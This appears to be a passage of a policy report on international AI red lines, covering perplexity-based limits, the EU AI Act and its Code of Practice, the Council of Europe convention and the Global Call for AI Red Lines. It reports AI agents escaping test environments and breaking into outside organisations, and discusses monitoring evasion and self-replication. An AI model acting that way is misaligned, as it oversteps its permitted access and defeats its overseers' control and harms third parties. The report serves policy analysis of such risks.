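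The two executives argue for common rules because a cautious company otherwise falls behind. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and they wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic had cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, so a shared limit would address a weakness of voluntary commitments. But Downes dismisses the new proposal as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits", and Constantin observes that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 the same two executives had wanted an international agency to check compliance.

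OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.08 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. They measure it after pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and receives rewards.

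OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the measure a week earlier and published the company's own scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute cap. If a developer finds a way to train a better model with the same compute, the model's perplexity falls, which moves it closer to the limit. One METR commentator considered perplexity directionally much better than compute for this reason (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

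### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns during reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability they score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

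A developer can also easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic's models practise tasks in thousands of environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

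Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The Beijing scientists wanted their red line on deception to forbid something close to the ability to evade monitoring, which Kaplan would measure instead.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the first objection. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). On this estimate, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a cap gave those companies a reason to work harder on everything else.

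The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning towards its compute limit, so it would cover gains from that training that a perplexity limit would miss. A perplexity limit would register more efficient pretraining, which a compute limit misses. A treaty could use both, but perplexity would be harder to check. Inspectors can estimate compute from the chips, but to measure perplexity they would need access to the model and an agreed set of texts that the developer had not trained it on.

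OpenAI's proposal sets no first limit, so it doesn't settle the case of the example model. The model's help with a pathogen would matter only when the developer had to show its safeguards.

### Who has backed a ban

By December 2025, more than 100 members of the British Parliament, from several parties, had supported ControlAI's campaign. The statement they signed warns that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security. It calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for the prohibitions in *A Narrow Path*. Most of the signatories do not speak for the government, which rejected mandatory testing a year later.

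The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, does call for a ban on developing superintelligence, and it has much wider support. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Mary Robinson, who later also signed the 2026 leaders' call for control. More than 100,000 people have since added their names.

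Like OpenAI's limits, the Statement's ban is conditional, but it could only be lifted for all developers at once. OpenAI's proposal lets a developer move on once it demonstrates enough safeguards, whereas better safeguards would not earn any single developer an exemption from the Statement's ban. The ban works as a red line for as long as it lasts. The Statement could unite people as far apart as Bannon and Robinson because it is only a sentence long and doesn't address compute, inspectors or sanctions.

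No government appears to have endorsed any of the four drafts or submitted one to an international body. In the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but a bill from two legislators does not commit the United States. This report therefore lists every country as "no reply" on both the prohibitions and the duties in these drafts.

This is weak evidence against pairing bans with duties, since no state has sponsored the drafts and governments have never had to answer them. The drafts differ in what they would offer a hesitant government. The nuclear treaty let its members keep a valuable civilian industry. MIRI's regulated tier ends well below the models that American and Chinese companies already sell, so those two governments would give up new frontier models in exchange for safety and the continued use of existing ones. Aguirre's tier would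 leave most of the present industry legal, so it should be easier for both to accept but would restrain them much less.

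## The European Union's AI Act

Like the draft treaties on superintelligence, the European Union's AI Act combines prohibitions with duties, but it has been in force since August 2024 and binds 27 countries. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, contrasts it with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most other AI regulation. The Act's prohibitions mostly concern manipulation and surveillance. The dangers that the Beijing scientists wanted to outlaw, such as self-replication and help with weapons, appear only among the risks that developers have to manage.

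### What the Act prohibits

Article 5 originally banned eight practices, which artificialintelligenceact.eu lists in full. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may use AI to:

- manipulate people, through subliminal or deceptive techniques, into decisions that cause significant harm
- exploit someone's age, disability or social situation to similar effect
- score people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties
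- predict from profiling alone whether someone will commit a crime
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sort people by their biometric data to deduce, for instance, their race, politics or sexual orientation
- identify people in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions.

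The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats these bans as red lines. They are use red lines, because a company may build a model that could do all eight things as long as nobody sells or uses it for them. The ban on manipulation comes closest to a behaviour red line, because it also covers systems that distort people's decisions even if that is not their objective. None of the eight forbids a model that can copy itself or help design a weapon. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

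The last ban has exceptions that work like a licensing rule. Police may still use real-time identification to find abduction victims, prevent a terrorist attack or locate suspects in serious crimes, but national law must allow it and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments passed in July, added two bans that took effect on 2 December. One covers realistic sexual images and recordings of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to systems intended to produce such material and to those that foreseeably produce it and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

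The ban on selling apps designed to undress strangers is a red line, since no safeguard makes such an app legal. The rule for general image generators is a threshold, because a generator stays legal if its filters are good enough. The preamble to the amendments states that the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" involved.

Even so, no earlier ban in Article 5 depended so directly on what a system can do. Legislators could adapt the wording to weapons by banning the sale of models that foreseeably help people make pathogens unless reliable safeguards prevent it. That would resemble the companies' promise in Seoul, except that regulators and courts would decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

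### Duties for the largest models

The Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU market, for instance to public health or security. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, regulators presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class, though its developer can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models with similar capabilities, which partly compensates for a fixed compute threshold becoming outdated.

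artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the text of the four main duties. Developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, sale or use
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
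- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

According to the European Commission, developers of open-source models in this class have the same duties, and all developers must notify it when developing such a model. But developers don't need permission to train or release one.

*EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks among the systemic risks. The Act's preamble also mentions models that make copies of themselves. The EU has therefore recognised most of the dangers on the Beijing list, but it requires developers to reduce them and does not forbid the AI abilities that create them.

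### A code that lets companies set the limit

The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Independent experts appointed by the Commission addressed this in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing red lines 16 months earlier.

In its chapter on safety and security, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and decides in advance what it will accept. It then tests the model, allows a margin for error, and proceeds only if it judges every systemic risk acceptable.

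CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own level of acceptable risk but must set it in advance, so they cannot simply relax it as a launch approaches. The Seoul commitments also use such thresholds, but the Code adds outside scrutiny. Signatories must give the AI Office a report on the model's risks before release, according to the law firm BCLP, and must explain later changes to their safety frameworks.

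By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer had signed. A company that does not sign the Code still has the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way.

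### The example model in Europe

Suppose a company that has signed the Code develops the example model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and wants to sell it in the EU.

1. The company checks Article 5. Copying weights on command and helping a novice with a pathogen are not on the list, so no ban applies.
2. The model will be three times over the compute trigger. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, which may be before training starts.
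3. The company sets its limits. It might decide that a model is unacceptable if it gives novices substantial help with biological weapons or copies itself without instructions.
4. Tests show that the model gives only some help and copies itself only when told to. The company judges both risks acceptable. If the results were worse, it could add safeguards and test again.
5. The company sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model without needing the Office's approval.
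6. If the model later copies its weights to an outside server by itself, the Code gives the company five days from learning of this to report it. The AI Office could then test the model and require the company to restrict or withdraw it.

Step 3 largely decides the outcome. A competitor that set its limit at "any help to a novice" would have to add safeguards to an identical model or keep it off the market. The regulator could challenge the company's looser limit as a failure to mitigate systemic risk, but it would have to show that the company's judgement was inadequate.

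### How governments received the two parts

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained prohibitions but no specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament demanded strict ones in June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without penalties. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany also had promising developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

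Governments resisted some of the prohibitions too. Parliament wanted a complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, but governments insisted on exceptions for police.

The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for models, but limited the strictest ones to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and left much of the detail to a code of practice. Few if any European models had used that much compute at the time, so the strictest duties would fall mainly on American companies, which probably made them easier for France and Germany to accept. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and all 27 governments approved it in May.

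All 27 states therefore reach "binding law" on the scale of state support, for both these prohibitions and the duties. They voted on a single package, so the result doesn't show how many would have accepted either part alone. But the 2023 dispute suggests that adding duties doesn't always make a ban more attractive. The EU's three largest economies were ready to accept prohibitions on uses without binding rules for models, and adding those rules put their support at risk. They kept supporting the package because the regulated tier was narrow enough to spare their own companies.

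Pressure to loosen the Act continued after its adoption. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and the Commission proposed delays that November. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. According to the preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendments did not postpone the duties for the largest models.

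Legislators delayed some duties and extended the prohibitions in the same law. The new bans were probably easy to support, since no government wanted to defend apps that digitally undress people, much as few armies wanted lasers designed to blind. Their adoption is weak evidence that the same governments would ban an AI ability their own companies or security services valued.

### The first use of the new powers

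| Part of the Act | Kind of rule | Applies from | Maximum fine, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | Prohibitions on uses | February 2025, with two more from December 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 55 | Duties for models with systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable a year later | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk systems | Duties for particular applications | December 2027 or August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

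Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for neglecting its duties. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

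The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum found that a year after the first prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. Many national bodies are responsible for enforcing the bans, while the AI Office alone supervises the models.

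Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first difficult cases. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

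On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The EU has therefore just reached "enforcement" for its duties, because it has used the law to question particular companies, but it has not accused either of a breach. It remains at "binding law" for the prohibitions.

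Several civil society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Uuk reports that they object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about compute use and test results.

### Whether the law reaches models under test

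The planned investigations may depend on the Act's research exemption. Article 2, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale. If the exemption excluded everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect. A defender of the companies could reply that the duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market, and that the developer must then look back at how it built the model.

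The agents did reach real companies, but an accidental escape hardly resembles the "testing in real world conditions" that the exemption also excludes. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale during the test, because the exemption covers only work before a model's release.

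According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own system can count as placing the model on the market once it puts the system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company that used an unreleased frontier model for its daily work might therefore have duties under the Act, while one that only experimented on it might not.

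If the lawyers are right, the Act leaves a large gap between European law and the Beijing red lines, which would apply even inside a laboratory. Under the narrow reading, a developer could create a model that copies itself and attacks other computers, and the Act's duties would begin only when the developer tried to sell it. Other laws, such as those on hacking, would still apply.

### The Council of Europe's convention

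In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature a treaty with weaker obligations than the AI Act. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires parties to identify, assess and mitigate the risks that AI poses to those values. Each party need only "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with them, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about facial recognition in public places and both comply.

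In 2021 the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty suggested that it should provide for bans on AI with unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. But the final text names no use that every party must ban.

Negotiators also softened the rules for companies. The convention fully covers public authorities, but each party can decide whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or address their risks through "other appropriate measures". The United States, which took part as an observer, had sought this flexibility, while the EU wanted companies covered. Governments can also exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention largely excludes research.

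The choice about companies resembles Gilligan's solution of letting states commit to different levels, and it may have helped to attract signatures. The EU signed on behalf of its members, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine also signed. But the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members, and no signatory appears to have ratified it by the end of 2025. The United States also signed under the Biden administration, and the administration that followed opposes global governance of AI.

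These countries have signed the convention, but it does not bind them until they ratify it. Their signatures count as modest support for risk management duties, though the convention contains no duties specific to frontier models. Their scores for prohibitions stay the same, because they have promised only to consider bans.

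## The 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting in New York marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. The campaigners behind it asked all governments to agree on some bans on AI, whereas parties to the Council of Europe's convention promise only to consider such bans. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, that Stuart Russell founded.

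### What the signatories asked for

The signed text is less than a page long. Its signatories warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and that people may find it increasingly hard to stay in control. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and want the lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by then. This deadline gave governments 15 months, while the experts in Geneva took three years just to describe an autonomous weapon.

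The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* contains no specific red lines. Its website gives examples, but the organisers endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easy to sign, since people worried about surveillance and people worried about superintelligence could both support it. But sympathetic governments had nothing specific to accept beyond the idea that some red lines should exist.

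The signatories also want the agreement to build on companies' existing promises and to hold all developers to "shared thresholds". The Seoul commitments let a developer continue if its safeguards are good enough, so governments could arguably satisfy this part of the text without banning anything outright.

### Ten examples

By July 2026 the website listed ten possible red lines. Six concern uses, and would forbid:

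- giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons
- using autonomous weapons to kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- AI that lets users believe they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating minors
- using AI that is more persuasive than human experts to manipulate large populations.

The other four concern behaviours. The one on self-replication covers developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The organisers took it from the Beijing statement but dropped its requirement that a human also assist.

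A second red line would prohibit deploying AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction or violates the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't cover developing such AI, so a company could build a model of this kind and study it in a laboratory. In a March 2026 report, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons. The organisers suggest that such work could help define the red line.

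The "termination principle" would prohibit developing any system that people could not switch off immediately if they lost meaningful control of it. It comes from the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 text supported by hundreds of experts. In the organisers' summary, the original principle requires people to shut a system down once they can no longer ensure control. The Global Call's version applies earlier, because the developer must have a way to stop the system in place before anything goes wrong. Read strictly, it would rule out publishing a powerful model's weights, since the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers.

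The last example, on cyberattacks, forbids only the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, so a developer could release one under suitable controls. This makes it a threshold under the definitions used here. The example also covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. If defenders became faster, a model that had crossed that line could later fall below it.

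### Licences in the explanatory notes

The signatories ask for enforcement but don't specify who should enforce the red lines. The organisers address this in a list of questions and answers on the website, where they describe three levels:

- a binding treaty, so that companies cannot avoid the rules by moving abroad
- national regulators, which would license advanced AI systems, conduct mandatory safety audits and impose severe penalties
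- an impartial international body, modelled on the IAEA, which would develop auditing standards and check that systems from any company or country comply.

The Global Call pairs prohibitions with licensing only in its explanatory notes, and the organisers caution that the notes may not reflect every signatory's views. Signatories therefore want red lines and some way to enforce them, but do not necessarily support licensing.

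The organisers of the Global Call present licensing as a way to enforce the bans, whereas the duties in the weapons talks are meant partly to limit the harm that legal weapons do. A regulator that examines every advanced system before release might discover that one of them can copy itself. This could fill a gap, since most of the absolute bans that Schwab and colleagues found specify no way to detect a breach.

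Two of the historical precedents the organisers cite offer a rough test of whether such duties deter states from joining. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and also requires members to declare certain industrial chemicals and admit inspectors to their plants. Its inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Each treaty has about 190 members, so the inspections evidently deterred few governments. However, most of those governments had no chemical weapons to give up, and those with large chemical industries had a reason to join because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members.

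### The example model

The example model probably does not cross the red line on self-replication, as long as it copies itself only on command. It may cross the line on weapons through the help it gives a novice, because this line, like the World Economic Forum's version, sets no minimum amount of help. In that case, the developer could keep the model in its laboratory but not deploy it. On the same reading, the line might also ban a model that merely explains a biology textbook well.

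How the termination principle applies depends on where the copies go. If both servers belong to the developer, its staff can switch them off. If a user can order the model to copy itself to a rented machine abroad, there may be nobody who could stop that copy immediately, and the principle would then prohibit developing the model at all.

The model's training compute, 3 × 10^25 FLOP, makes no difference to any of this. It might affect whether the developer needs a licence, but the organisers don't define the "advanced AI systems" that regulators would license.

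### Who signed

The launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 individuals and 70 organisations as supporters, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. By July 2026 the call had the support of more than 300 individuals, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, and over 90 organisations.

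Most signatories who had run a government had left office. Besides Santos and Robinson, they include Francisco Sagasti, a former president of Peru, and Enrico Letta, a former prime minister of Italy. The signatories still in office were mainly legislators, such as Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, the California state senator who authored Senate Bill 53.

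Two signatories worked more directly for governments. The website describes Audrey Tang as Taiwan's cyber ambassador and Adetola Salau as a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister. Neither entry suggests that the person signed on their government's behalf, so this report still lists Taiwan and Nigeria as "no reply".

Several senior employees of AI companies signed, including Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who later suggested limits based on perplexity, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. China's Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as a company. Z.ai publishes the weights of many of its models, which the termination principle would arguably forbid, but the signed text endorses no particular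 line, so the company could support it without contradicting itself.

### The route to an agreement

The organisers proposed several steps that could lead to an agreement by the deadline:

1. At the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, states would endorse initial red lines, building on the Seoul commitments.
2. A coalition of willing countries would promote the idea in the G7, G20 and BRICS groups.
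3. The UN's new scientific panel would publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable.
4. The UN Global Dialogue would consult widely on red lines and summarise them in an outcome document in Geneva in July.
5. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or ministers from willing states would launch talks on a binding treaty.

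The Delhi summit produced a declaration without any red lines. The AI Impact Summit (2026) text deals mainly with access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth, and it contains the word "voluntary" ten times. On safety, the participants recognise the importance of security, industry-led measures and "appropriate policy frameworks", and acknowledge a platform for sharing technical tools. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. Fortune (2026) reports that the Indian government also announced separate voluntary commitments by leading AI companies.

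Eighty-seven countries, the EU and a UN development fund are listed as endorsing the Delhi declaration. The countries include China and Russia, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The number of countries has grown from 27 in Seoul to 57 on the first list in Paris and 87 in Delhi, but each text has committed them to less than the one before. The Delhi declaration contains no prohibitions or duties, so it doesn't change any country's score for either.

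The G7 was a more promising setting, since France held the presidency and had named AI safety as a priority. At their June summit in Évian, the leaders adopted nine declarations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes commitments to protect children, including coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Other discussions on AI covered supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's scheme for reporting on AI safety. The call's organisers had hoped this scheme would supply the first members of their coalition.

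Although the scientific panel's co-chairs, Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, had both signed the Global Call, they declined to recommend any policies when they presented the panel's preliminary report, arguing that doing so would politicise its evidence. The panel plans shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The last could cover red lines, but it will miss the deadline if the panel publishes it in 2027.

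### The Geneva Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Global Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities in his opening speech, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. That day, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two co-chairs, told reporters that governments should manage the risks without stopping innovation, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026).

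The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. As UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them, they saw agreement emerging in four areas:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it
- gaps in infrastructure, data and skills prevent many countries from benefiting
- AI must respect human rights, and in particular must not harm children
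- no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Red lines are not among them, and the consultations before the meeting help explain why. According to Tanner and colleagues, the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most others put safety first. Governments without frontier developers may have little to gain from a ban on models they could not build, whereas access to computing power and training would help them immediately.

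EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis of the statements made in Geneva, reached a similar conclusion. The main recurring theme was access to AI and the ability to govern it. Participants differed on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned explicitly but Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not. This difference matters because campaigners usually appeal to human rights to justify red lines on uses such as mass surveillance.

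The UN human rights office and two civil society coalitions did hold a side session devoted to red lines. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records the view that some uses of AI are fundamentally incompatible with human dignity and that governments should prohibit them or impose moratoriums. Participants also wanted the people affected to help decide where to draw the lines.

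The organisers call red lines the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. The record in Delhi, Évian and Geneva suggests that states can agree on red lines for child protection but not for the other examples. One of the EU's new bans, which covers child sexual abuse material, fits this pattern. Outside child protection, governments mostly found it easier to agree on training and infrastructure than on prohibitions.

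Neither option for the last step had materialised by late September, when the organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations. A group of more than 27 heads of state and government had just called for humans to keep control of AI. The organisers welcomed this but evidently did not regard it as the start of treaty talks. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the second Dialogue opens on 3 May 2027, four months after the Global Call's deadline. The co-chairs will try to find common ground on priorities there.

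### Diplomats and national leaders

The organisers cite their contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries as a sign of progress. They held six workshops in their first six months, in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. They say the attendees included representatives of Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark, the EU and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. They quote no government official endorsing a red line.

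The organisers report that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harm to children. The results were probably less independent than the organisers suggest, because the same campaign convened all six workshops and its website lists examples in each of these areas. The overlap may still show that people from different countries worry about similar things.

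Serving officials spoke in more general terms in public. Three days after the launch, several spoke at an AI safety event at UN headquarters, where the organisers presented the Call. Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, wanted AI to comply with human rights and humanitarian law. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that public trust "has to be earned". A South Korean official stressed safety in research, and an Indian official wanted AI to serve democratisation. None of the remarks quoted in Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* supports a red line, so none counts as a "mention in a speech" for the prohibitions.

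The organisers also write that Chinese Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis have supported binding international guardrails on AI. They give no quotations, and the public record supports this claim better for some of the three than for others.

Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, but he died five months before the Global Call began. In 2025 Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is quite different from a binding limit. At the Paris summit, Vance had warned against excessive regulation, and it would be a mistake to count him as a supporter unless he has said otherwise himself.

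The website's case is stronger for two red lines on how AI is used, because governments have already accepted them in some form. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation in 2021 that rejects using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, and the presidents of the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither text is binding or limits the capabilities a frontier model may have.

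### Criticism and replies

Transformer noted at the launch that the signatories had not specified any red lines. The organisers say scientists and diplomats should define them together. Anthony Aguirre, who spoke at the UN event, similarly described scientists sharing what they know and politicians agreeing on the limits. That is a reasonable way to write a treaty, but it needs a forum, and each forum the organisers suggested spent 2026 on other subjects.

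A related worry is that nobody would enforce the red lines. The organisers concede that there is no global authority for AI and suggest that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes could help verify compliance. Most of the network's members have no power to act on their test results, so governments would have to give them that power before they could enforce the red lines.

The most serious objection is that the countries that matter most may not act on the call. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) called it unlikely that the United States and China would slow down to adopt red lines, and compared the steady stream of such appeals to "experts screaming into the void". Transformer expected little effect on policy, mainly because of American opposition. The United States rejected international control of AI at the UN the same week.

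In reply, the organisers point out that rivals signed the nuclear and biological weapons treaties during the Cold War, and that smaller countries have concluded treaties without the great powers, such as those banning landmines and nuclear weapons. The second argument seems weak for frontier AI. A country that joins the landmine ban gives up its own mines even if its neighbours don't join. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would cover roughly a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of that computing power and China has 15%. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and the treaty has not eliminated any warheads.

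Aguirre also rejected the fear that red lines would stop innovation. He argued that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and that societies can choose among many paths, not just how fast to follow one. His argument is more persuasive for some red lines than for others. A ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches would have almost no effect on industry, while a strict termination principle could end the open release of powerful models.

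### Türk's call

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that he shared the concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He called for agreed red lines as a minimum, along with independent verification and closer security cooperation within the industry. He also planned to write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks within their control.

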